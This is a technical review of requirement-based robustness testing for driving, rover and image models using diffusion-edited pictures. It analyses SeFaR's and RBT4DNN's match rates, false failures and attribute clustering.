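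People judged that more than 99.7% of the altered ImageNet photographs still matched their labels. But repainting a scene is more likely to change whether a traffic rule applies than whether a label such as "bird" is correct. For example, a red traffic light and a green one can have the same outline, so preserving the edges wouldn't stop the diffusion model from changing the signal.

Filtering can remove some bad edits. When Soroco and colleagues changed the colour of traffic lights for their training data, they kept a picture only if a vision-language model found a plausible light of the intended colour and if the edges around it had barely changed. They used similar checks for the other kinds of edit, and kept 56% of all their edited images.

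### One school bus edit from prompt to verdict

Suppose the seed shows a school bus 8 metres ahead in the ego vehicle's lane with its stop sign out. A silver car is in the lane to the left, and nobody is directing traffic. The driving model outputs an acceleration of −0.2, so it satisfies the requirement not to accelerate. The tester chooses the attribute VehicleToLeft:Color.

The prompt might be: "Repaint the car in the left lane in a different colour. Keep its shape, size and position. Keep the school bus, its stop sign, the road and the camera view exactly as they are." The negative prompt might be: "repainted bus, folded stop sign, moved vehicles, extra people, missing lane lines".

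The editing model then makes several versions. These five invented results show what can happen:

| Edited picture | Acceleration | SeFaR's loop records | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is green and nothing else has changed | −0.1 | pass | pass |
| The car is blue and nothing else has changed | +0.1 | failure | genuine failure |
| The car is green and the stop sign has folded in | +0.1 | failure | false failure, because the requirement doesn't apply |
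| Both the car and the bus are green | −0.2 | pass | no evidence, because the bus is no longer a school bus under Virginia law |
| The car is still silver | −0.2 | pass | no evidence about colour |

The loop reports two failures in five tests. Only the first two pictures are fair tests of colour, and the model fails one of them.

To find out whether the blue car's colour caused the failure, the tester could repaint the car silver as a control, then make it blue again with a mask that follows its outline. If the model brakes for the silver version and accelerates for both blue versions, the colour is a convincing explanation.

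### Editing video

The requirement in this example relies on the stop sign because a single picture can't show that a bus is standing still or that its lamps are flashing. A driving model that takes several frames at once could use both cues, but testing it would require edited video.

Editing each frame separately is the simplest method, but the results may not match from one frame to the next. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Mirage* that when an earlier tool, R3D2, inserted a vehicle this way, the vehicle's shape and reflections gradually changed. Mirage starts from a video with a computer-generated vehicle pasted in and corrects the lighting and shadows across several frames at once. The table compares the results on complete frames. The first measure is the difference from the real video, as measured by a vision network, and the second is the mismatch between neighbouring frames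 after allowing for motion. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Difference from the real video | Mismatch between frames |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle pasted in without correction | 0.112 | 7.4 |
| R3D2, frame by frame | 0.072 | 11.3 |
| Mirage | 0.069 | 10.0 |

Mirage improves on R3D2 in both columns, but the uncorrected video is the steadiest. The corrections that make a vehicle look right also add some flicker, which is a serious problem in a test about flashing lamps.

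Mirage was trained on clips of nine frames, or 0.9 seconds at ten frames per second, which is too short to show a full cycle of a lamp that flashes once a second. The model's video encoder also mixes information from neighbouring frames. Wang and colleagues found traces of frame 5 in the encoder's output for frame 7, and passing such output directly to the decoder caused ghosting. They avoided this by taking the fine detail from an encoder that handles one frame at a time. With a flashing lamp, ghosting could leave a glow in frames where the lamp should be dark.

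LangDriveCTRL turns a driving video into a 3D scene with a fixed background and separate moving objects, each with its own path. Given an instruction, the program can remove, replace or insert an object or change its path, and then it renders a new video. The tester therefore has some of the control over a recorded street that a simulator would give. For example, a bus whose path is a single point must be stationary, and the program can calculate its distance from the ego vehicle.

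The last step, in which a diffusion model makes the rendered video look more natural, can also change what the video shows. In one example from He and colleagues, it erased the roof light of an inserted taxi. Across their tests of inserted and replaced vehicles, the share of videos that matched the instruction fell from 87.7% before this step to 65.5% after it. The researchers then added a vision-language model that inspects the result and adjusts the diffusion settings for up to five rounds, which raised the share to 85.3%. A requirement to keep clear of vehicles still applies to a taxi without its roof light, but a requirement that depends on a school bus's stop sign no longer applies if the sign is erased.

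On 30 scenes from Waymo's public driving data, GPT-4o judged that LangDriveCTRL removed, inserted or replaced the right vehicle in 82.2% of cases. The figure was 51.8% for editing the first frame and generating the rest of the video from it, and 46.3% for Cosmos, a model that edits video directly. When instructed to insert a black sedan, Cosmos left it out and added pedestrians. An error like this could make a test of S3 unfair.

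LangDriveCTRL took about 17 minutes per edit on one graphics processor, after roughly two hours of preparation for each scene. A thousand edits, as many as SeFaR makes for one attribute, would take nearly 12 days on the same hardware, not counting the preparation. Ordinary code may be a faster and more reliable way to make lamps flash. Once the video contains a stopped bus, a script can brighten and darken the pixels of its lamps on a fixed schedule, so the tester knows which frames show them lit.

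## Checking that the precondition still holds

SeFaR's loop checks only the model's output, so it can record false failures. If an edit to the background turns a green light red and the model correctly brakes, the loop records a failure of S3, the requirement to accelerate on green. A developer who trusted this result might retrain the model to accelerate at red lights.

Besides checking the model's output, a tester needs to verify that each generated picture still satisfies the precondition. The precondition match rate is the share of generated pictures that pass this second check. Mozumder and colleagues have used trained classifiers, yes/no questions to a vision-language model, and human assessors for it.

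### Classifiers, questions and people

For road scenes, RBT4DNN uses a separate classifier for each glossary term, such as "in the same lane". Each classifier is a ResNet-101, a standard network already trained on photographs, that is trained further on a balanced set of pictures with and without the term. A program then combines the classifiers' outputs according to the logic of the precondition. It accepts a picture for S3 only if the outputs indicate a green light for the ego vehicle's lane and no vehicle that is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres.

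The classifiers had an average accuracy of 94.5% across all the datasets, but errors can accumulate when a precondition has several terms. To measure the combined effect, Mozumder and colleagues ran the classifiers on held-out images whose labels satisfied the preconditions. Perfect classifiers would have accepted all of these images. On average, the driving classifiers accepted 94.8% and the face classifiers only 85.2%.

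Some of the errors were in the labels. The classifiers accepted only 54.6% of the images labelled as showing a person with eyeglasses and wavy hair. When the researchers looked at ten of the rejected images, one person was not wearing glasses and four did not have wavy hair.

SeFaR reuses the driving classifiers and adds similar ones for the NASA rover, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. For the Mars images, it prompts a vision-language model, MiniCPM-o-2_6, for a yes-or-no answer on whether the image has what the precondition describes. This needs no training, but Mozumder and colleagues don't report how accurate the answers are on Mars images. A model that always answered yes would produce a match rate of 100%. A tester could rule this out by asking the same question about images without big rocks, which are easy to find using the dataset's labels.

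For the school bus requirement, asking separately about the lane, the stop sign and anyone directing traffic would show which part of the precondition an edit had broken. Checking the 10-metre limit would probably need another method.

People are slower, so it makes sense to show them only the failures. In the RBT4DNN study, fewer than 90% of the tests passed in ten cases, and several of the researchers independently inspected 30 random failures from each. They considered all 300 pictures realistic and disagreed about whether the precondition held in only 1.7% of them. They were judging their own tool, so outside assessors might have been stricter.

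### How often the precondition holds

SeFaR's average match rate is 93.4%. The table shows the rate for each dataset.

| Images | Check | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (SGSM) | classifiers | 91.3% |
| NASA rover (RRAV) | classifiers | 95.5% |
| Mars (AI4MARS) | vision-language model | 99.7% |

RBT4DNN's average for driving is lower, at 82.3%, with a range from 65% to 97%. Its task is harder because it generates each scene from scratch, whereas SeFaR edits pictures that already satisfy the precondition.

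The lowest match rate, 65%, was for S5, which applies when the ego vehicle is in the leftmost lane and not in an intersection. Mozumder and colleagues show four S5 pictures that the classifiers rejected. None shows an intersection, and in three the ego vehicle is clearly in the left lane. The fourth has no lane markings, so it is hard to tell which lane the vehicle is in. The classifiers were therefore wrong about at least three of the four, which suggests that the true match rate is higher.

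The test on held-out images allows a rough correction. Let q be the true share of pictures that satisfy the precondition, s the share of those that the classifiers accept, and f the share of unsuitable pictures that they wrongly accept. The measured match rate m is then

$$m = qs + (1-q)f, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

If the classifiers accept 94.8% of suitable pictures (s) and no unsuitable ones (f), correcting for their errors raises SeFaR's figure from 91.3% to 96.3% and RBT4DNN's from 82.3% to 86.8%. If they wrongly accept a fifth of unsuitable pictures, the corrected figures are 95.3% and 83.3%. The papers don't report f, and s may be lower on edited pictures than on the simulator images used to measure it.

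SeFaR's weakest case is S3 with changes to the background. The match rate was 84.3% when the edit could change the whole background, 80.5% when it changed natural elements, and 71.4% when it changed the density of trees. Mozumder and colleagues inspected samples of these pictures and concluded that the classifiers underestimate the match rate, because the road and the surrounding objects had stayed the same. But they note that the green light is not always clearly visible in the seed image.

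The unchanged road is good evidence for one part of the precondition, that no car is within 10 metres, but much weaker evidence about the light. If no green light is visible in the seed, none will be visible after an edit that preserves everything else. A classifier that rejects the edited picture may then be right, and a model that doesn't accelerate may be cautious. Extra trees could also hide a light that was visible before.

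The usual classifier error doesn't explain the low figures either. With s at 94.8%, the 71.4% for tree density rises to 75.3% at most. The classifiers could be much worse on these pictures, but the papers don't report how well they do on them. A tester could settle this by discarding every seed in which people can't see the green light, then repeating the edits on the rest.

### The S3 case: a test in which every sampled failure was false

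RBT4DNN's test of S3 shows how badly false failures can distort a result. About 11.3% of the tests failed, but in all 30 failures that the researchers inspected, the picture showed a vehicle too close in front, so the precondition did not hold.

S1 applies to such a scene and requires the model's acceleration to be zero or less. A model fails S3 when its acceleration is in that same range, so in all 30 pictures the driving model had satisfied the rule that did apply.

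A sample of 30 can't prove that all the failures were false. If 10% of the failures had been genuine, a sample that size would have included no genuine ones about 4% of the time, so the genuine share was probably below 10%.

Mozumder and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 11.3% for S3. They calculate it as

$$(1-p)(1-t),$$

where p is the match rate among the inspected failures and t is the pass rate. This is the share of *all tests* that are false failures. For S3, p is 0 and 1 − t is 0.113, so the result is 11.3%. The share of *failures* that are false is 1 − p, or 100%. A reader who sees that false positive rates were "below 11.5%" could easily conclude that about nine failures in ten were real.

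After the researchers retrained the image generator on a narrower set of images, the reported failure rate fell from 11.3% to 0.1%. A developer now has one false alarm per 1,000 tests to investigate instead of about 113. None of the failures inspected before or after retraining was a genuine violation of S3, so the driving model also looks much better.

The same formula makes another result look better than it is. RBT4DNN tested three image classifiers on the requirement to label an animal with an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs as some kind of insect. The reported false positive rate is 2.3%, but at most about 6.3% of these tests failed, so more than a third of the failures were probably false positives.

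### How many of SeFaR's failures could be false

SeFaR's published match rates cover all the edited pictures, not just those on which the model failed, so the number of false failures is uncertain. In 1,000 tests that followed SeFaR's overall averages, 66 pictures would break the precondition and 163 tests would fail. Between 0 and 66 of those failures would be false, depending on how many of the 66 pictures the model failed on.

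| What happens in the 66 unsuitable pictures | False failures | Genuine failures | Share of failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes on all of them | 0 | 163 | 0% |
| It fails on them as often as on the others | 11 | 152 | 7% |
| It fails on all of them | 66 | 97 | 40% |

The table shows that a match rate of 93.4% is compatible with anywhere from none to 40% of the reported failures being false. It doesn't estimate the number of false failures in SeFaR's results, because the averages combine very different requirements.

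The unsuitable pictures also distort the failure rate among valid tests. Only 934 pictures meet the precondition, so the model's failure rate on them is between 10.4% (97 of 934) and 17.5% (163 of 934).

The limits are more informative for a single requirement. When SeFaR changed the whole background under S3, about 637 of every thousand tests failed, and the classifiers rejected the pictures in 157. Even if the model failed on all 157, the other 480 failures would be genuine. Mozumder and colleagues argue that the high match rate and their own inspection rule out unmet preconditions as the explanation. If the classifiers are right, unmet preconditions can't explain most of the failures, but they could explain up to a quarter.

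The conclusion is less secure for narrower changes. Under S3, 19.2% of the lighting edits failed. If those pictures matched the precondition only as often as those with altered trees, 28.6% of them would be unsuitable, so every failure could be false.

A tester can narrow the range with little extra work by calculating the match rate for the failing pictures alone. SeFaR requires no new images for this because its classifiers already check the edited pictures. Inspecting 30 failures for each attribute, as in the RBT4DNN study, would help catch classifier errors.

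### Why failures attract unsuitable pictures

The S3 case has many parallels in earlier work on test generators. These programs usually start from a picture that a classifier labels correctly and alter it until the classifier's label changes. They count this change as a failure, which assumes that the correct label is still the same. But if a program turns a 5 into a convincing 1, "1" is the correct label.

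In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) checked whether five test generators for image classifiers produced valid images. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. They hired 220 people to look at images that had fooled classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs. Two people judged whether each image was valid, and the researchers dropped any image on which the two disagreed.

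Most images were valid, but many no longer matched their original label. For house numbers, people considered 90% of the images from a generator called Sinvad valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. Across the five generators used on house numbers, an average of 38% of valid images kept their label. On photographs, every generator preserved the label in at least 83% of its valid images.

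The study also tested two automatic validators. They use a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary pictures, and reject a picture if the reconstruction is poor. They accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. They rejected almost all the black-and-white house numbers from one generator, although people found 61% of them valid. They also accepted all 20 of Sinvad's photographs. People agreed with each other on ten of those photographs, and judged four of the ten invalid.

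Validators of this kind detect unfamiliar pictures, so they can miss a familiar one that breaks a precondition. They would not have helped with S3, because they would classify a road scene with a car 8 metres ahead as familiar.

Better image generators have reduced the problem for some subjects. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared three kinds of generator using 364 assessors. Their program made small changes to the generator's internal description of a picture, kept the versions that brought the classifier closest to a mistake, and repeated this until the label changed. The table shows the results for the diffusion model with the smaller of two step sizes. An image counts as valid only if both of its assessors judged it valid.

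| Subject | Images that fooled the classifier | Valid | Valid and still the original class | Share of failures confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 | 14% |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 | 23% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37% |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45% |
| Pizza (ImageNet) | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |

The search helps to explain these low shares, because one easy way to stop a classifier from labelling a picture as a teddy bear is to make the picture look less like a teddy bear. SeFaR doesn't search in this way, because its editing instructions don't depend on the model's output. But keeping only the failing pictures still selects for edits that changed the scene.

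A high validity rate in a random sample is therefore reassuring only if failures are common. The 99.7% figure for DILLEMA came from 300 images that Baresi and colleagues drew at random from all the images their tool had generated. Invalid images this rare could explain only a small part of a high failure rate, but they could account for all the failures of a very reliable classifier.

A tester can also compare each edited picture directly with its seed. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this for lane-keeping systems in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. A segmentation model marked the road in both pictures, and a program rejected the edit if the similarity score for the two road shapes was below 0.9, where 1 means identical.

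People compared 108 pairs, half of which the program had accepted, and reached a two-thirds majority on 87. They agreed with the program that 48 were valid and 20 invalid. The program had wrongly accepted 3 pairs and wrongly rejected 16, so its strict threshold kept out most of the invalid pictures but also a quarter of the valid ones. The paper reports the 3 wrong acceptances as 3% of all pairs, but a tester uses only the accepted pictures, and 3 of the 51 accepted pictures with a majority verdict were invalid, or about 6%.

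Comparing road shapes wouldn't detect a car that had moved closer. For S1, a similar program could compare the position and size of the vehicle ahead in the two pictures.

### When the editing itself causes the failure

Even if the precondition holds, the model may fail because of traces left by the editing rather than the attribute the tester meant to change. *ImageNet-E* (2023) raised this problem for an earlier set of test images, made by cutting out objects and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The pasting left obvious artefacts, so it was unclear whether classifiers failed because of the background or because the pictures looked unlike anything in their training data.

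Diffusion models leave subtler traces. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*, explain that such a model typically compresses the picture, edits the compressed version and then decodes it. This can alter areas well outside the part that the user wanted to change, even with a mask. Lee and colleagues use the effect to detect edited images. They pass a picture x through an encoder E and a decoder D and measure what changes:

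$$r = |x - D(E(x))|.$$

Content from a diffusion model has already been through a similar process, so it often changes less than a real photograph. A person may see nothing wrong with the picture, but a driving model could still respond to traces of the generation.

Less realistic editing can also produce more failures. Baresi and colleagues compared an editor that redraws the whole picture from an instruction with one that repaints everything except the road. People found the first editor's pictures less realistic. In simulated drives through a dust storm, a forest and darkness, the lane-keeping system DAVE-2 had 74 collisions and lane departures with the first editor and 10 with the second. The researchers suggest that the lack of realism may have misled the driving systems. The first editor's pictures were also further from the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect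 of artefacts.

A control edit, like repainting the silver car silver, can measure this effect. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used such a control with Qwen-Image-Edit, from the same family as SeFaR's editor. The editor made two versions of each of 500 photographs, one with an object removed and one meant to stay the same. The vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B then classified whether a sentence followed from the picture, contradicted it or did neither. The table shows how often its answer differed from its answer for the original.

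| | Nothing meant to change | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers, then explains | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Model reasons, then answers | 8.0% | 13.8% |

Removing an object changed more answers than the control did, by 5.8 percentage points in both rows, so artefacts don't explain all the changes. But the control changed more than a third as many answers as the removal did in the first row, and more than half as many in the second. Without the control, a tester would have attributed all the changes to the missing object.

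The study also filtered its edits, rejecting a pair if more than 20% of the pixels had changed or if less than half of the changed area lay within the object that the editor was supposed to remove. Only 35.5% of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from the other passed all the checks. Three people then judged 60 of the remaining pairs, and in 93.3% of their judgements the editor had removed the right object. A similar filter would suit SeFaR's changes to a car's colour, where most of the changed pixels should lie on the car. It wouldn't suit changes to the weather or the whole background.

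SeFaR's experiments don't include a control edit, but some of its results serve a similar purpose. Under S1, 1,000 edits to the background caused no failures, while 39.7% of the tests with a green car failed. The same editor made both sets of pictures, so the traces it leaves in any picture don't seem to make this model accelerate behind a close car. Repainting could still damage the car itself, for example by blurring its outline. But only 11.3% of the tests with a blue car failed, so damage common to all repainted cars can't explain most of the failures with green ones.

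No such comparison is available for background edits under S3, S5 and S6, which caused far more failures than repainting the car did under S1. A tester could run each of the 100 seeds through the editor ten times with an instruction to change nothing, then count how many of the 1,000 copies fail.

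## Which attributes cause failures, and how often

After setting aside the false failures, a developer still has to find out what caused the genuine ones. When SeFaR replaces the vehicle in front, the new one can differ in type, colour and size all at once, and a model that accelerates behind it may be reacting to any of these. SeFaR's second algorithm, DetectViolatingFeatures, looks for changes that many failing pictures share. SeFaR then makes new edits that change only those attributes.

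### From failing pictures to a named attribute

The algorithm receives pairs of images, each made up of a seed and an edited version on which the model failed. It takes five steps for each attribute:

1. It gathers the failing pairs from edits of that attribute and of the broader attributes above it in the tree.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, compares the two images in each pair and reports which of the attribute's listed children have changed. If the list ends in an underscore, a second prompt asks for any other change.
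3. A language model turns each description into 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. A clustering program groups the descriptions that lie close together. "Blue", "blue" and "Dark Blue" end up in one cluster.
5. SeFaR keeps the clusters that cover the most pairs and files the failing images under them.

As published, the last step assigns an image to a cluster only if every difference reported for that image belongs to the cluster. An image described as both "green" and "truck" would then fit neither the green cluster nor the truck cluster. SeFaR keeps these unassigned images, so a tester can still look at them.

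For requirement S1, which forbids accelerating close behind another vehicle, the search took three rounds. In the first, SeFaR replaced the whole vehicle in front, and the failing pairs pointed to colour and type. In this round the vision-language model could name only the child attributes that the experts had listed, because it otherwise tended to jump to fine details. In the second round, SeFaR went back to the original seeds and changed only the colour or only the type. The failing colour edits formed clusters for blue, green and teal, although nobody had listed teal. The failing type edits most often involved trucks. The third round tested the narrower attributes one by one.

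Between rounds, SeFaR can drop an attribute that caused no failures and postpone one that caused few. It stops when it runs out of attributes or reaches either the ends of the branches or a limit the user set.

### Common among failures or common among edits

The size of a cluster measures how common a change is among the failures. A developer wants to know how often the change leads to a failure, which is a different quantity. Bayes' rule connects the two:

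$$P(\text{blue} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{blue})\; P(\text{blue})}{P(\text{fail})}.$$

If the editing model paints most cars blue, P(blue) is large, and blue will dominate the failures even if it is harmless. These invented results for 1,000 colour edits include the passing edits for comparison:

| New colour | Edits | Failures | Share of all failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
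| Blue | 700 | 77 | 64% | 11% |
| Green | 100 | 40 | 33% | 40% |
| Other | 200 | 3 | 3% | 1.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12% |

Blue has the largest cluster of failures, but it would have accounted for 70% of failures even if every colour had failed at the same 12% rate. Making a car blue is slightly less likely to cause a failure than the average edit. Green is the colour most likely to cause one.

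Mozumder and colleagues write in their introduction that SeFaR analyses both failing and passing images, but the published algorithm receives only failing pairs, so it can't calculate the last column. Describing the passing pairs as well would fix this, but would take about eight times as many comparisons in the example.

SeFaR gets the failure rate differently. In the next round, it makes 1,000 blue edits and 1,000 green edits from the same 100 seeds, so each colour has a known number of tests. This also separates the effects of attributes that happened to occur together. For example, if the editing model had made most of its new trucks green, the first round couldn't show whether the colour or the truck caused the failures, but repainting the original cars could.

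SeFaR's results show why this round is needed. The cluster for blue covered 69% of the image pairs, but blue caused failures in only 11.3% of the tests that targeted it, compared with 39.7% for green. If each picture shows one new colour and the failure rates were the same in both rounds, then green covered at most 31% of the pairs, and the editing model must have painted cars blue at least about eight times as often as green.

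The new round can correct a cluster that is too large, but it doesn't help with an attribute that never formed a large enough cluster. In the example, a colour that appeared in five edits, all of them failures, would make up only 4% of the failures and might never get a round of its own. The new round also doesn't separate changes that the editing model always makes together, such as green paint and darker windows.

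### Reading concepts from inside the model

SeFaR treats the model under test as a black box. Two of its authors also worked on a method that examines a model's internals. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) studied a ResNet18 classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as truck, ship and dog. They split the classifier into an encoder, which turns a photograph into 512 numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a label.

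The numbers mean nothing to a person, so the researchers translated them. CLIP, a vision-language model, represents images and phrases in one common space, where a picture of a truck lies near the words for it. Hu and colleagues fitted a map from the classifier's numbers z to that space. They could then check, for example, whether the classifier's internal version of a photograph was closer to "wheels" than to "ears":

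$$\cos(Mz + d,\; t_{\text{wheels}}) > \cos(Mz + d,\; t_{\text{ears}}).$$

M and d define the map, t is CLIP's representation of a concept, and the cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. With 18 concepts, there are 324 such comparisons. For each one, the researchers calculated how often it held for correctly classified trucks and for misclassified trucks, then took the difference.

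The classifier got 163 of 5,000 test photographs wrong. For the 145 of these that CLIP itself got right, Hu and colleagues fed the translated numbers to CLIP. If CLIP still gave the right label, the encoder had worked correctly and the fault was in the head. They found 84 head errors and 61 encoder errors. To check the method, they damaged the classifier on purpose. When they spread the damage through the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But when they damaged only one block of the encoder, it attributed 1,183 to the encoder and 3,064 to the head.

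The comparisons that differed most between trucks with encoder errors and correctly classified trucks mainly involved wheels or text, with differences of 0.25 to 0.45. Only eight trucks had encoder errors, so a difference of 0.25 amounts to two photographs.

Unlike SeFaR's clustering, this method has a baseline, because it compares wrong cases with right ones. But its result is a correlation, because nobody changed the wheels in any photograph. It also couldn't have discovered an unlisted concept like teal, because people chose the 18 concepts in advance. A tester could use the method to suggest attributes and then edit those attributes to see whether they matter.

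### Green cars and green trucks

RBT4DNN and SeFaR both tested the same driving model, a ResNet34 network. Mozumder and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.010 for steering and 0.331 for acceleration, or typical errors of 0.1 and 0.58 after taking square roots. If acceleration runs from −1 to 1, as it does in the rule-checking tool M4PC, an error of 0.58 is enough to turn moderate braking into acceleration.

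For S1, four changes to the vehicle in front stand out:

| New vehicle in front | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Green | 39.7% |
| Green truck | 25.5% |
| Blue | 11.3% |
| Truck | 10.5% |

Each row comes from 1,000 edits, but these aren't independent because they started from only 100 seeds. In the worst case, where each seed fails either all ten times or not at all, the rate for blue would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The gap between blue and truck is too small to be meaningful, but green stands out even then. Mozumder and colleagues don't report a separate rate for teal.

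The green truck is the odd result. If green paint and the truck shape each caused failures independently, the combination should fail in

$$1 - (1-0.397)(1-0.105) = 46\%$$

of tests. It failed in 25.5%, far less than green paint alone.

One explanation lies in the choice of seeds. Every seed is a picture on which the model already passes, so a test of one attribute can reveal harm but never benefit. A truck fills more of the frame than a sedan and may make the model brake harder on most seeds, even if it causes failures on a few. In a test of trucks alone, harder braking is just another pass. Combined with green paint, it could cancel a failure. Suppose the model outputs −0.10 for the original car, green paint adds 0.15 and the truck shape subtracts 0.08:

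| Vehicle in front | Acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original car | −0.10 | pass |
| Green car | +0.05 | failure |
| Truck | −0.18 | pass |
| Green truck | −0.03 | pass |

Alternatively, the editing model may have used different greens in the two sets of pictures. When asked for two changes at once, it may have produced duller paint or coloured only the cab. Comparing the shades would test this. Comparing the accelerations, which the tested model already outputs, would test the first explanation.

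### Failures when the background changes

Mozumder and colleagues report that the pass rate dropped sharply when SeFaR changed the whole background, and they give 36.3% for S3, 9.7% for S5 and 14.4% for S6. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the pass rate fell *to* these values or *by* these amounts. The first reading fits the rest of their account better. They call the performance low and report that narrower edits passed much more often. A fall of only 9.7 points under S5 would have left little room for that improvement. On the first reading, the failure rates for all seven driving requirements are:

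| | The model shall... | Failures after changing the whole background |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | not accelerate | none |
| S2 | decelerate | none |
| S3 | accelerate | 63.7% |
| S4 | not steer right | none |
| S5 | not steer left | 90.3% |
| S6 | not steer left | 85.6% |
| S7 | not steer right | none |

In the table, changing the background caused violations of the requirement to accelerate, but of neither requirement against accelerating. It also caused violations of both requirements against steering left, but of neither requirement against steering right. The researchers don't discuss this pattern, but a model that braked slightly more and steered slightly further left in response to almost any edited background would produce it.

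If that is what happened, S1, S2, S4 and S7 passed because the outputs moved in the permitted direction, and their perfect scores are not evidence that the model ignores the background. The shift to the left could also be tiny. The correct steering angle on a straight road is about zero, so a model whose output changes from −0.01 to +0.01 fails S5, just like one that swerves into oncoming traffic. The seeds differ between requirements, so the pattern is only a clue. Publishing the average change in steering and acceleration for each set of edits would show whether this explanation is right.

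The same driving model passed at least 99.7% of RBT4DNN's tests for S5 and S6. SeFaR took its seeds from the same image generators, so almost any image they produced would have qualified as a seed. The failures therefore came from the edits. Either the new backgrounds were unlike anything in the simulator, or the editing left traces that affected the model. A control edit would help distinguish these explanations.

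Narrower edits caused fewer failures. Under S3, changing the lighting caused failures in 19.2% of tests. Under S5, changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests and changing traffic-light poles in 26.7%, though a pole may sometimes turn the scene into an intersection, where S5 doesn't apply. The vision-language model had discovered both attributes. Changing both at once under S5 caused failures in 51.3% of tests, and changing the skylight together with buildings caused failures in 40.8%.

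Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the model's weakness, but the first pair's results can be explained without amplification. Two independent causes with failure rates of 29.1% and 26.7% would together make 48% of tests fail, and the observed 51.3% is well within the uncertainty of a sample built from 100 seeds. The two changes seem to add up for S5, whereas they partly cancelled out for the green truck.

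Failures became less common as edits to the background became narrower, but more common as edits to the vehicle in front did. A broad edit to the vehicle gives it one of many colours, most of them harmless, and later rounds focus on the harmful ones. Broad background edits change the sky, trees, buildings and light at once, so the effects of these changes can add up.

### The NASA rover and the Mars images

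NASA's experimental rover, RRAV, drives on roads and paved paths around a campus. Its detector is a YOLOv8 network trained on about 11,000 images of people and traffic cones. SeFaR tested whether the detector still labelled a cone or a pedestrian in the rover's path after the background changed, and found failures for both. In one example, the detector failed on a cone after SeFaR changed the shadows of the trees. As in the driving tests, changing a whole group of background features caused more failures than changing one. Mozumder and colleagues take this as evidence that features interact, but a wider edit also alters more of the picture, which could itself cause more failures.

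AI4MARS is a collection of greyscale photographs from NASA's Mars rovers, with labels for sand, bedrock and rocks. The researchers trained DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation model, and required it to label big rocks. Changing the other surface elements caused no failures, nor did strong winds or sun glare. Dust storms caused failures in 2.4% of tests. With so few failures, a person could check in minutes whether the rocks were still visible through the dust.

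The dust storm result exposes a weakness in the search. Passing a general edit is weak evidence that the vision model will pass specific versions of it that the editing model rarely produces. When SeFaR changed the weather without specifying how, the vision model passed every test, and most of the pictures showed strong winds. The researchers' rule of dropping attributes that cause no failures would have ended the search there, but they tested the three listed kinds of weather anyway. If 50 of the 1,000 general weather edits had shown a dust storm, each with a 2.4% chance of failure, there would still have been a 30% chance of seeing no failures.

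SeFaR has an advantage over collected photographs for testing models in dust storms, because the available Mars images contain none. How serious the failures are depends on what counts as labelling a rock. If a patch of correct pixels is enough, a model could miss most of a rock's outline in the dust and still meet the requirement.

### What the average of 16.3% leaves out

Mozumder and colleagues report that, on average, 16.3% of tests revealed a lack of robustness. Of the 12 combinations of a requirement and a feature tree, six had no failures at the top level. They excluded those six, then brought Mars weather back in through its narrower attributes. The average therefore leaves out background changes under S1, S2, S4 and S7, and surface changes on Mars.

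If each combination counted equally and the five missing ones had a failure rate of zero, the average would fall to about 9.5%. That average would still depend on the search, because SeFaR's later rounds test attributes that have already caused failures. A different list of attributes, or one more round on the worst of them, would change the average for the same models.

### Failures on newly generated scenes

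RBT4DNN generates scenes for each requirement instead of starting from pictures that the model gets right. Mozumder and colleagues generated ten batches of 1,000 scenes per requirement and found failures for 17 of the 19 in their main study. The face tests used a classifier that detects eyeglasses.

| Requirement | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Very thick 7s | more than 10% |
| Five other rare kinds of digit | about 3% |
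| Eyeglasses with brown hair or a hat | more than 10% |
| Eyeglasses with a moustache or a bald head | more than 10% with one of two image generators |
| Eyeglasses with black or wavy hair | less than 10% |
| S1, S2 and S3 | more than 10% |
| S4 to S7 | none for two requirements, 0.3% for the other two |

The failure rates for eyeglasses are less alarming than they look, because the classifier's ordinary error rate was already nearly 10% (its accuracy was 90.34%). The moustache and bald-head results depended on how the researchers had labelled the generator's training pictures. Both requirements passed more than 90% of the time when the labels came from people, but neither did when they came from a vision-language model.

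For black and wavy hair, the researchers compared a few failing pictures with a few passing ones and suggested that the person's gender might play a part. Until someone counts the men and women in all the pictures, this suggestion has the same weakness as a cluster of blue cars. An edit that changed only the apparent gender would be a better test.

The driving model fails more often on the requirements for acceleration (S1 to S3), which it predicts poorly, than on those for steering (S4 to S7), which it predicts well. S2 requires the model to decelerate at a red or yellow light. Failures of S2 were very common, and most of those the researchers inspected were genuine, whereas all the S3 failures they inspected were false.

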